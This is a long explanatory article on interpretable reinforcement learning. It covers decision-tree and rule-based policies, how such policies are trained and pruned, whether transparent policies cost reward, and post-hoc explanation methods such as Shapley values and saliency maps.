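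*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that avoids hardening by using hard tests on single features throughout training. When the agent acts, the program rounds μ to 0 or 1, so the agent follows one branch and reaches one leaf. When the program computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve, a technique called a straight-through gradient. In the left column of the grid world, the agent acts as if μ were 0, but the gradient still shows which way to move the threshold.

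With SYMPOL, people read the same tree that earned the reward in training. Marton and colleagues measured the gap between the score in training and the score of the final readable policy, in units of the typical variation between runs. A gap above 0.8 counts as large. The gap was close to zero for SYMPOL, 3.1 for hardened soft trees and between 2.5 and 3.4 for distilled trees. SYMPOL's trees had a depth of seven and up to 255 nodes, but pruning reduced them to about 50 nodes on average.

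The straight-through gradient is an approximation, because it is computed for a smooth tree that the agent never uses. Training is also unstable. If an update changes the test at the root, many states go down the other branch and reach leaves tuned for different situations. Marton and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times as much as at the start. During training, they also estimate returns with a full neural network that the finished policy doesn't need. Even so, SYMPOL averaged −57 in Lunar Lander, compared with 241 for a network.

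In one of their examples, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. Reading the tree showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, which led to the goal because the goal was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree included tests for the goal itself. Networks trained on the original grid failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen this by reading their weights.

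### Evolution and shared episodes

Social Interpretable Reinforcement Learning, the method of Custode and Iacca, breeds trees by evolution and leaves the choice of actions to Q-learning.

Each tree begins as a list of 1,000 whole numbers. A grammar turns the list into a tree by using the numbers in turn to choose between options. For example, where the grammar allows either a leaf or another test, an even number produces a leaf and an odd number produces a test. Other numbers set the weights and thresholds. Each leaf holds one value per action, much like a row in a Q-learning table.

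In the collaborative phase, all the trees control one agent in one copy of the environment, and the program carries out one of their proposed actions at random. Every tree then uses the resulting reward and next state to update the value of that action in its own leaf, even if it proposed a different one. This works because Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose.

Custode and Iacca call the random choice "voting". If 70 of 100 trees output the same action, the agent has a 70% chance of taking it. Early in training the trees output nearly random actions, so the agent explores widely. As more trees learn what works, the agent takes the most common action more often, but it still occasionally takes others. Custode and Iacca also tried majority voting and following the best tree, and found no significant difference in the scores.

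In the individual phase, each tree plays a few episodes alone and continues to learn. Trees with higher average scores are more likely to have descendants. To make the next generation, the program repeatedly compares two trees and keeps the better one, then changes some of the numbers in that tree's list or sometimes combines the lists of two trees.

The savings come from the fact that one shared episode teaches every tree at once. With p trees, g generations and e episodes per tree, the older method without sharing needs p × g × e episodes. With eᵢ individual episodes per tree and e꜀ shared episodes per generation, the new total is

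p × g × eᵢ + g × e꜀

In the earlier example with 100 trees and 50 generations, running 3 individual episodes for each tree in each generation, plus 100 shared episodes per generation, takes 15,000 + 5,000 = 20,000 episodes, compared with 50,000 without sharing. Each tree also learns from 103 episodes per generation instead of 10.

The real experiments were larger, with 500 trees, 100 generations and 800 or 1,000 shared episodes per generation. Savings on the six benchmark tasks ranged from 43% to 76%. The highest was for Lunar Lander, where the older method needed an unusually large number of episodes, 2.5 million, to do reasonably well. The saving was at most about 56% on the other five tasks. The new method still took at least 250,000 episodes per task, while Custode and Iacca give rough minimum figures of 1,000 to 10,000 for the neural networks in their comparison. The saving also depends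 on the simulator being the slow part of the process, as it usually is when the trees are small.

The word "social" in the method's name refers to how the trees learn, not to whom the agent meets. None of the six tasks includes a person or a second agent, and the finished tree acts alone. The method does not prepare it to deal with others, such as a nurse in a corridor or a partner in a kitchen.

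The method also restricts what the policy can do. For robots with several motors, each leaf sets one motor to one of seven values and all the others to zero, so a simulated walker with six joints can drive only one joint at a time. Learning becomes slow when there are many possible actions, because the method has to try every action at each leaf.

A small tree from this method can still take work to understand. The best tree for balancing a pole on a cart has a single test:

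−0.224x − 5.024θ − 0.684v − 1.678ω < 0.285

Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and turning speed. If the test is true, the tree pushes the cart one way with a force of 0.67, and otherwise it pushes the other way with a force of 1. The policy fits on one line and is easy to calculate, but even Custode and Iacca, who trained it, had to experiment to find out why these particular numbers worked. They guessed that the tree estimates where the cart and pole are about to be, and they tested the guess by varying the coefficients and watching the score.

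### Pruning

Trees from any of these methods usually contain some tests that can be removed without changing the policy's behaviour. If both branches below a test lead to the same action, a program can replace the test with that action. It can also delete a test whose result follows from earlier tests, such as "x ≤ 1.2" on a branch where x is at most 1.

Further pruning changes the policy. Custode and Iacca ran each of their best trees for 100 episodes and removed any node that received less than 0.5% of its parent's visits. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, combine visit counts with a check on the return. They start with a distilled tree of up to 1,024 leaves, remove a batch of the least visited nodes and run the policy again. If the return has fallen too far, the program puts the batch back, splits it in half and tries removing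 each half separately. In the end, it restores only the nodes whose removal lowered the return too much. On most tasks this worked better than cutting the tree off at a fixed depth or merging branches in which nearly all the examples had the same label.

In a version of Lunar Lander, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and scored about 237, while a tree pruned to 32 leaves scored 206. A tree with 121 leaves, from an earlier stage of the same pruning run, scored only 137. Scores varied between episodes with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 160 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Ringer and Tokic judge readability by the number of leaves alone and call for user studies to test that measure.

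Pruning rarely visited branches is risky for agents that work among people. A hospital robot might need the branch for "a child has run in front of me" only once in 10,000 steps, so pruning by visit count would remove it. Checking whether pruning lowers the return would prevent this only if a child runs in front of the robot during the test episodes.

### Rules and programs

Some researchers write the policy as rules instead of a tree diagram. A rule list is a tree in which every true test leads straight to an action, so a person can read from the top and stop at the first rule that applies. Other systems use logical rules with variables, which can refer to "any enemy nearby" instead of a particular object. According to Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, these systems often depend on building blocks that experts design for the task.

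A rule ensemble adds up the outputs of many rules or small trees. It can represent more complicated behaviour than a single short list of rules, but the reader has to follow all the contributions to find out which action the policy will take. Marton and colleagues leave ensembles out of their study because they consider a policy with hundreds of trees uninterpretable.

People can edit a policy that is written as a program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distil a network into a tree and then print the tree as a Python program of nested if-statements. The program can test single features or the difference between two features, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. In a game, such a difference is often a distance, and testing it replaces many separate tests on the two positions.

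They used this to correct a policy for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. The game gives points for killing enemies but none for picking up each diver, so the network and the program had both learned to neglect the divers. The researchers added one if-statement about the divers at the top of the program, which sends the submarine up. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%, without any retraining. In Pong, they noticed that one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake did no harm until the researchers used a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. They fixed it by replacing one variable name.

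The same method gives a less readable result on a farming task. The expert policy was a human rule that applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, respectively. The distilled program chose exactly the same actions, and an agricultural expert agreed that it relied on sensible features. But each of its five tests subtracts another quantity, such as the number of days since planting or the weight of the grain, from the amount of nitrogen. A difference between nitrogen and days has no obvious meaning, so the program is harder to understand than the rule it copies, which fits in one sentence.

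A language model can also write the whole policy as code. In 2022 a team at Google used one to turn written instructions into short Python programs for a robot, which called ready-made functions to find objects and move the arm. Such a program doesn't have to be trained on reward, and a programmer can read it before the robot moves. But without that training, the program hasn't been tested against a reward, and the functions it calls may themselves be neural networks. A programmer might then understand the line "if the cup is empty" without knowing how the robot decides that a cup is empty.

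### Who checks the concepts?

If a robot has a camera, the inputs to its decision tree need to be concepts that a person would recognise, rather than pixels. People used to define these concepts and label examples by hand, but vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can now do much of this work.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to prepare the inputs for a decision tree. Given a description of the task and some example images, the model lists the features that seem to matter. In a skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. The model then writes code to measure each feature. Because vision-language models sometimes report things that are not in an image, the code works from object outlines that a separate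 program finds. The code is too slow to run at every training step, so the researchers use it to label a set of images and train a small network to imitate it. They then train the decision tree on the network's outputs by reinforcement learning, with hard tests and straight-through gradients. An engineer can read the code that defines "sideways speed", but the decision tree gets its measurements from a network that only approximates that code.

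*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a real robot arm that does kitchen jobs such as heating bread and making coffee. A tree chooses the next skill, for example "open the microwave", and a separate neural controller carries it out, so only the choice of skill is transparent. The tree learns by imitating expert choices rather than from reward.

A language model first proposes a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "bread inside microwave". The researchers remove by hand any that are ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to see. A vision-language model, GPT-5.1, then marks each remaining concept as true or false for an image. To save money, it labels only the first of every 50 images after a skill begins, and the other 49 receive the same labels. A small layer learns to predict the labels from image features, giving each concept a value between 0 and 1, and the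 tree tests those values.

In one case the robot was about to open the microwave when it should have closed it. The researchers could see in the tree that the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578, even though the bread was inside. When they set the value to 1, the tree chose the right skill. With an ordinary network, they would have had trouble telling whether the robot had misread the scene or followed a bad rule.

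This kind of diagnosis depends on the concepts matching their names, which wrong labels can prevent. GPT-5.1 may mislabel an image, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unreliable for subtle visual details. Even if the first label is right, its copies can be wrong. For example, when a robot puts bread into a microwave, "bread inside microwave" becomes true partway through the 50 images. Wen and colleagues accept copying labels as an approximation and say it worked well in practice. They manually reviewed the names of the concepts, but the labels came from GPT-5.1.

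The training objective can also make a concept's value represent something other than what its name describes. The layer that produces the concept values is trained both to match the labels and to help predict the expert's next skill. On the coffee task, giving the second goal more weight raised the completion rate, the share of the job done before the first wrong choice, from 44% to 80%. On the cola-serving task, too much weight made the results worse, and Wen and colleagues warn that it can distort the concepts. A value called "cup empty" might then partly encode "the expert usually pours next", which would improve the robot's choices but make the printed tree misleading.

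The thresholds give some reason to be careful. In another example, the tree treats a cabinet door as open if its value is above 0.29, but a reader who sees only the words "cabinet door open" won't know that the value isn't a simple yes or no. People could check the concepts by labelling a few hundred new images from the robot's camera, including some taken mid-movement, and comparing their labels with whether each value falls above or below its threshold.

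## Does a transparent policy earn less reward?

Many researchers assume that a policy must give up some reward to be readable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the general version of this belief a myth (Rudin, 2018). She was writing mainly about models that help people decide on matters such as bail and medical care. She wants these models to be readable from the start, instead of opaque with explanations added afterwards.

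### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that when the data are structured and the features mean something to people, deep networks often predict no better than short rule lists or other simple models. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate.

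Reading a model can also help make it more accurate. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and preparing the data again, and the most accurate models they found were short.

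Rudin also criticises a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units and is not based on data. Rudin doubts that anyone could fairly draw such a curve by comparing the 1984 algorithm CART with a 2018 deep network. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence on policies, because many distilled trees still come from CART.

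*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model. It also says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable one. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), a survey, repeats the view that interpretability versus accuracy is "in general, a false dichotomy". But Rudin's examples are predictions, where an error in one case does not change the next, whereas a policy's errors affect the situations it faces later, as with the car that drifts toward the kerb.

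The opposing view is that hard tasks need more capacity than any readable policy has. For example, a tree with a depth of three has at most eight leaves, so it can use at most eight different actions, while the Atari game RoadRunner has 18. A deep enough tree can use all 18, but at some depth nobody can read it any more.

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, concede that researchers had found strong opaque policies for Go, chess and Atari games but no readable ones. They add that readable ones may still exist. A failed search does not rule this out, but the possibility is not much help to an engineer who needs a policy now.

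### The maze theorem

Mansour and colleagues prove that in one family of tasks readability costs no reward at all. Their maze is an infinite grid in d dimensions with k box-shaped obstacles, whose sides run parallel to the axes. The agent moves one step along one axis at a time, every step costs 1, and the episode ends at the goal. For every such maze, some optimal policy is a decision tree whose depth is

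O(log k + 2ᵈ)

The O means the depth grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. In a flat maze 2ᵈ is 4, so doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few tests. Each test is linear, meaning it can compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold.

The proof extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds lines through the goal. In two dimensions, these lines cut the plane into rectangles, each wholly inside an obstacle or outside all of them. From any point in a rectangle outside the obstacles, the agent can reach any of the four corners without hitting anything. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest path always goes to one of these corners and then from corner to corner to the goal. There are at most (2k + 1)² corners, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can compute each one's distance to the goal.

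Suppose the goal is at (0, 0). One obstacle covers x from 3 to 6 and y from −1 to 1, and another covers x from 1 to 3 and y from −6 to −3. An agent at (2, −2) is in the rectangle where x is between 1 and 3 and y is between −3 and −1. The tree establishes this by binary search, halving the list of possible lines with each test, which is where log k comes from. It then compares the corners:

| Corner | Steps to the corner | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
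|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, −3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, −3) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The agent heads for (1, −1). A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners to compare, which gives the second term. In 20 dimensions that is more than a million corners, so the result is useful only in low dimensions. The method also requires a complete map of fixed obstacles, and the only randomness it allows is a fixed chance that the agent stays where it is, so it does not cover a corridor with people walking through it.

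Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues assume, without checking, that the tree is readable because it is a tree. The objection has some merit, because depth measures only the work of following one decision, which is one of Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. A flat maze with 100 obstacles can have 201 lines in each direction, which make 202², or 40,804, rectangles. The agent needs only about 20 tests to choose a move, but the whole tree can have tens of thousands of leaves. A much smaller optimal tree may exist, since many rectangles could share an action, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

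Kohler and colleagues also cite user studies in which people found trees that test one feature at a time easier than models that use equations, such as trees with linear tests. This matters less here because most tests in the construction compare one coordinate with one number. Only the last few, which compare the corners, use sums.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between transparency and reward on standard tasks. They trained 15 kinds of small policy to imitate larger trained networks. The policies were linear formulas, two types of decision tree (ordinary trees and trees with linear tests) with 4 to 128 nodes, and networks with layers of 2 to 16 units. Of the roughly 40,000 policies, 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only about 400 for Atari games.

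They then measured how long the plain-Python version of each policy took per action and how large it was. For each task, they kept the highest-return policy of each type and ran it for another 100 episodes. The second run matters because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

No type of policy was best everywhere. By both measures, a small network gave the best trade-off on LunarLander and a tree gave the best one on Pong. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing return. Only sufficiently simple policies solved Pong, perhaps because simplicity kept them from overfitting the training data. Fairly simple policies also solved HalfCheetah, a running robot whose state has 17 numbers. No policy tested reached the threshold on Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers and there are 18 actions.

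Kohler and colleagues also trained a model that uses the properties of a task to predict how readable a good policy for it would be. The number of state dimensions was the most useful property, accounting for 81% of the total importance in predicting the policy's time per action and 36% in predicting its size.

Seaquest is weak evidence that hard games need opaque policies. The small networks failed along with the trees, and the Atari games had few policies, none of them large. Imitation may have been the problem, since the student policies for the robots and the Atari games did not match their experts on average. A larger tree, or one trained from reward, might do better.

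### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later studies compare particular methods with networks. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate the value of each action by adding up the weights of ten if-then rules. The table compares some of their results with those of trees trained directly from reward and of distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Higher scores are better.

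| Method | Task | Readable policy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tree training (Marton and colleagues) | CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| | Acrobot | −80 | −72 |
| | Pendulum | −323 | −191 |
| | LunarLander | −57 | 241 |
| Distilled tree before pruning (Ringer and Tokic) | Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| | LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| | HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| | Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Ten rules per action (Yang and colleagues) | MountainCar | −147.7 | −147.5 |
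| | Taxi | −21.5 | 3.3 |

Readable policies earn close to what networks earn on several of the simple control tasks. On the walking and running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the trees earned about half as much as the networks. In Taxi, where an agent collects and delivers passengers on a grid, even a plain Q-learning table scored 10.6, and Yang and colleagues attribute the rule-based policy's weaker result to its fixed number of rules. Trees do better than networks on some tasks, especially those whose inputs are categories rather than measurements. In a small grid with a gap in a wall of lava, Marton and colleagues' tree scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

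Whether a policy counts as solving a task depends on who sets the threshold. The HalfCheetah tree scores far above the 3,000 points that Kohler and colleagues require, although it earns only 56% of its teacher's reward. The Walker2d tree passes Ringer and Tokic's threshold of 1,500 but would fail Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 2,000.

The choice of network matters just as much. The tree earns far less than the network in one LunarLander row and more in the other, partly because the second network was much weaker. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) has the same problem because it reports scores as a percentage of the teacher network's return. Its distilled trees kept 82%, 55% and 46% of the return of three LunarLander networks. Logistic regression, which here computes one weighted sum per action, kept 99% of the first network's return and earned 198% of the third's. The last figure is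 probably so high mainly because the third network was weak.

Qian and colleagues also found that a policy can copy a network closely and still score poorly. The tree matched the third network in 78% of states and the formula matched it in only 73%, yet the tree earned less than a quarter of the formula's reward.

### Three separate costs

A lower score can come from the limits of readable policies or from a poor search for one. Let J* be the best return of any policy, J_R the best return of any policy in a readable class, such as trees with a depth of three, and J_found the return of the tree that somebody actually trained. Then

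J* − J_found = (J* − J_R) + (J_R − J_found)

The first bracket is the reward lost by requiring the policy to be readable, and the second is the reward lost by not finding the best readable policy. Most experiments report only the total, using a trained network's reward in place of J*. The formula leaves out the hours people spend supplying readable inputs.

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, give a clear example of the search cost. They look for the best tree with a depth of three when all the transitions and rewards are known. Their program improves the tree in rounds, and in each round it sets up an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. On a task called firewire, with 4,093 states, they report these normalised returns:

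| Search method | Time | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Older exact method | 5 minutes | −0.01 |
| Older exact method | 60 minutes | 0.05 |
| New method from a random start | 60 minutes | −0.01 |
| New method, starting from the older method's 5-minute tree | 60 minutes | 0.64 |

All four trees belong to the same class, so J_R is at least 0.64. A researcher who saw only the first three results might have concluded that small trees cannot do this task. But the head start does not always help. On a task in which a tiger chases an antelope, Xiong and colleagues got 0.84 without it and 0.65 with it.

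In LunarLander too, transparent policies probably lose a lot of reward because training fails to find better ones. The distilled tree that Ringer and Tokic pruned to 32 leaves did far better than the directly trained one, though on a version of the game with different controls. The formula that kept 99% of its network's return has only 36 coefficients, nine for each of the four actions.

The reward lost to readability itself is harder to measure, because that requires knowing the best policy in the class, or at least a bound on it. In the mazes, the loss is zero for trees of the stated depth. It looks small in one maintenance problem. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree to plan bridge repairs, then prunes it to a single linear test with two outcomes. The pruned tree's results remained comparable to the network's.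 For Taxi the loss is unknown, because Yang and colleagues did not rule out a better set of ten rules per action.

On RoadRunner, Qian and colleagues' trees earned 99% of one network's return and 103% of another's. This does not show that a readable policy can match a network, because the trees' inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One test asks whether feature 9 is at most 20.51, and nobody knows what feature 9 measures. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, and plan to use vision-language models to give the features meanings. They also score the full trees but print only the top three levels of tests. A printed tree can therefore use at most eight of RoadRunner's 18 actions and cannot show everything the scored tree does. LunarLander supplies eight physical quantities, such as speed and angle, so a person can understand the tests the same method produces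 there.

Much of the disagreement with Rudin comes from the work needed to create meaningful features. Rudin's claim is about data that already has them, and in New York people created them by repeatedly working on the records. Researchers who start from pixels have not done that work yet. Poor inputs can also lower J_R. For example, if the object list given to a hospital robot's tree has no entry for children, even a very large tree cannot make the robot stop specifically for a child.

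### Can a computer measure readability?

These comparisons are worth little if the policies counted as readable are not actually readable. Kohler and colleagues did not test this with people. They defend their two measures by noting that the results agree with earlier work. Trees are more readable than networks when they measure time, as in the user studies, while small networks can be more readable than trees when they measure size, as Lipton suggested. This agreement is modest support, because two measures that can give opposite answers will agree with a wide range of earlier opinions.

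Running time and program size also don't capture some differences that matter to a reader. In Kohler and colleagues' example program for MountainCar, one line multiplies the car's position by −0.205 and its speed by 22.592, then adds the results. Python multiplies two numbers about as quickly as it compares them, but most people can compare two numbers at a glance and need paper for this multiplication. Running time therefore understates how much harder the formula is to follow than a comparison. Renaming a variable from "s[3]" to "ball_height" makes a program easier to understand, yet it increases the program's size.

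Counting leaves or rules has similar problems. Ringer and Tokic accept that people may find a larger tree easier than a smaller one if its features are clearer. Even the people who built a short list of rules can misread it by taking one rule at a time. In Yang and colleagues' policy for the card game blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of standing on a hand of 20 or more. Another subtracts 0.538 when the dealer shows at least a 9 and the player holds an ace and has at most 20. Both rules apply when the player has a 20 with an ace and the dealer shows a 9. Yang and colleagues interpret the second rule as a hint that taking another card could be better. But the rule only lowers the estimate for standing, and the agent's choice depends on the totals of all the rules for both actions.

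A simple structure does not guarantee predictable behaviour. In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) trained trees on recorded data, with a target return as an extra input. Small trees earned much less return, and trees large enough to compete were too big for people to check. The trees also reacted to changes in the target in ways that were hard to predict, although every test in them was open to inspection.

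Time, size and leaf counts are probably good enough to rank policies of the same type with the same inputs, such as a tree with eight leaves and one with 800. They are much less reliable for comparing a tree with a formula, or for deciding whether a nurse could use either. That would require testing the policies with people, and the kind of test matters. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in four states. A participant can answer all four questions correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing what the numbers mean or where Ms. Pac-Man will go next.

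## Can an opaque policy be explained after training, or explain itself in words?

On the walking and running robots, distilled trees earned about half as much reward as the networks they copied. This is the strongest reason for keeping an opaque policy, because outside a simulator lost reward can mean real harm. Suppose a network drives a car with one injury crash per million miles, and the best readable policy has two. A law requiring the readable policy would cause 100 extra injury crashes over 100 million miles, and being able to read the policy would do little for the people hurt. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that they are effective. By the same reasoning, engineers should test the network thoroughly, use it, and answer questions about it with separate tools. Many of those questions need only a short answer. *A Survey on Explainable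 Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation system that sends a driver on an odd route to avoid a traffic jam. One sentence would explain the route without anyone having to read the whole policy.

A trial shows how a policy behaves only under the conditions tested. The Pong program that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball played well until the opponent stood still. An explanation method can replace reading the policy only if it would have revealed a mistake like that. Rudin doubts that such methods are reliable, because any explanation simpler than the network must be wrong about it in some cases.

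### Shapley values

Feature attribution answers the question "which inputs mattered?" by giving each input a number. The best-founded version uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the features of the state, and the earnings are the change in the probability of an action when the agent knows all the features instead of none. Let v(C) be that probability when the agent knows only the features in the set C. With n features in a set F, the credit for feature i is

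φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum is over every set C that leaves out i. If the features become known one at a time, φᵢ is the average change when i becomes known, over all possible orders.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a car at a junction. A road sign gives the destination's direction (right) and distance (10 miles), and the car turns right. The paper compares two agents that behave identically when they can see the whole sign. The table gives the probability of turning right.

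| What the agent can see | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For agent A, learning the direction raises the probability by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0. For agent B, whichever feature comes first raises the probability by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0.

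The third row is hard to fill in because a trained policy always receives both features, so somebody has to decide what it would do with one missing. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the policy's actions over the states the agent visits in which the known features have the same values. But suppose a sign reading 10 miles always points right, and half of all signs point right. Then the average for "distance only" is 1, even for agent A, which ignores distance. Both agents now get 0.25 and 0.25, so the explanation no longer distinguishes them. In Pong, where the ball and the opponent's paddle almost always move together, this method would divide the credit almost equally between them, whichever one the network used.

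The alternative is to fill in the missing features independently of the known ones. A feature the policy never uses then always gets 0, which would expose the mistake in Pong. However, the policy has to respond to combinations it has rarely or never encountered, such as a sign that points left and reads 10 miles, so its response may mean little.

Beechey and colleagues also separate three things that earlier work often confused: the agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions about those outcomes. In their example, a left turn at the junction leads to an equally short route, so the sign affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels. The distance on the sign helps an observer predict the length of the trip, even if the car doesn't use it. An engineer who asks whether the sign "matters" could therefore get a different answer depending on which of the three they mean.

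Computing exact Shapley values also requires evaluating every combination of features. Eight features have 256 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so larger problems need sampling. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one attempt to make such estimates practical.

### Chosen episodes, counterfactuals and rewards

A person about to work with an agent may want to know how it usually behaves, which no single decision can show. Policy summaries present a short selection of episodes or moments. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm from 2018, picks states where the best action is worth much more than the worst, similar to how VIPER weights its training examples. For a hospital robot, it would leave out the empty corridors and include the moment when somebody stepped out of a doorway.

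Dramatic moments are not a fair sample, though. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) used a version of HIGHLIGHTS to choose ten states to represent 1,000 from a Pac-Man game. This version also has a setting for how different the chosen states must be. When the setting was low, the chosen states represented the game worse than ten random states did. The method worked best at the highest setting that still produced ten states.

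A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In the grid world, a network that goes right at x = 0.5 would go down if x were just above 1. For a hospital robot, the explanation might be that it would have gone to the other ward first if its battery had been above 20%. This is useful to someone who wants a different result, but several changes may have the same effect, and the numerically smallest one may be impossible to make in the building. Saulières notes that explainable reinforcement learning has relatively few methods of this type. When the input is an image, the method has to produce a whole altered image. In 2019, researchers trained a generative network to redraw Atari scenes so that the agent would choose another action.

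Reward decomposition shows what the agent is trading off. It requires a reward made up of meaningful parts, and the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each part. It then acts on the total. Suppose a hospital robot has these estimates for two routes:

| Part of the reward | Main corridor | Back corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 10 | 7 |
| Avoiding collisions | −4 | −1 |
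| Not disturbing patients | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

The robot takes the back corridor, giving up 3 on speed to gain 3 on collisions and 2 on disturbance. These numbers determined the choice, so the account is faithful, but it does not explain why the network puts the collision estimate at −4, and that estimate may be wrong. The method also cannot be used on a finished network that learned only the total, unless someone trains the separate estimates afterwards, and those may not match what determines the agent's choices.

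### Surrogate models

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) object in *From Explainability to Interpretability* that explanations of individual states do not let people predict what the agent will do in new ones. A surrogate model, which imitates the network while the network stays in control, is meant to make such predictions possible. Half of the works on surrogates in Saulières's survey use decision trees.

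Li and colleagues start from Shapley values. They collect states from 100 runs of a network, compute a list of Shapley values for each state, and group similar lists together, with one group per action. They then look for states on the border between two groups and fit a line through them. For one CartPole network, the border is

−0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018 = 0

where x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and turning speed. On one side of the border the formula pushes the cart left, and on the other side right. A second network, trained with a different algorithm, has a weight of −0.193 on the cart's position and nearly the same weights on the pole. A reader can see that it cares less about where the cart is, which would be hard to learn from thousands of separate explanations.

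The method weakens in larger tasks. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) applies it to Ms. Pac-Man, whose nine actions form 36 pairs, and fits a tree to one border state for each pair. As in RoadRunner, the tree's tests use numbered features with no known meaning, and 36 states are little data for describing a whole game. Even where a surrogate agrees with the network, it may reach the same action for a different reason.

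### Saliency maps and the test of faithfulness

A saliency map is feature attribution for images. In a common version, a program blurs or covers one patch of the screen, records how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image. It then colours the patches that had the most effect. Researchers have often read the result as a picture of what the agent is paying attention to.

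In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment. The best-known claim concerned Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents seemed to aim at gaps in the wall, called tunnels, and saliency maps highlighted the area around them.

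To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change the supposed cause and check whether the effect follows. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be highlighted too. Atrey and colleagues tested this with a version of the game that let them move the bricks, and found that the highlighting depended heavily on location. It grew weaker when they shifted the wall left and stronger when they shifted it right, and it did not carry over even when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle.

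The researchers ran two more tests in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. When they froze the score, randomised it, reset it or made it count down, the agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. When they moved enemies nearer or farther away, they found almost no correlation between distance and highlighting (between −0.063 and 0.039), although enemies had seemed to light up as they came closer.

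These experiments mainly refute people's interpretations of the maps. A map could correctly show that certain pixels affected the output in one frame, even if "the agent aims at tunnels" is a false generalisation from it. Huber and colleagues tested the maps themselves, using five methods on four Atari games. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and redrew the map. A faithful map should change a great deal, because the network is now different. Maps from most of the methods did, but those from one popular method changed little when they randomised the output layer, which most directly influences the action.

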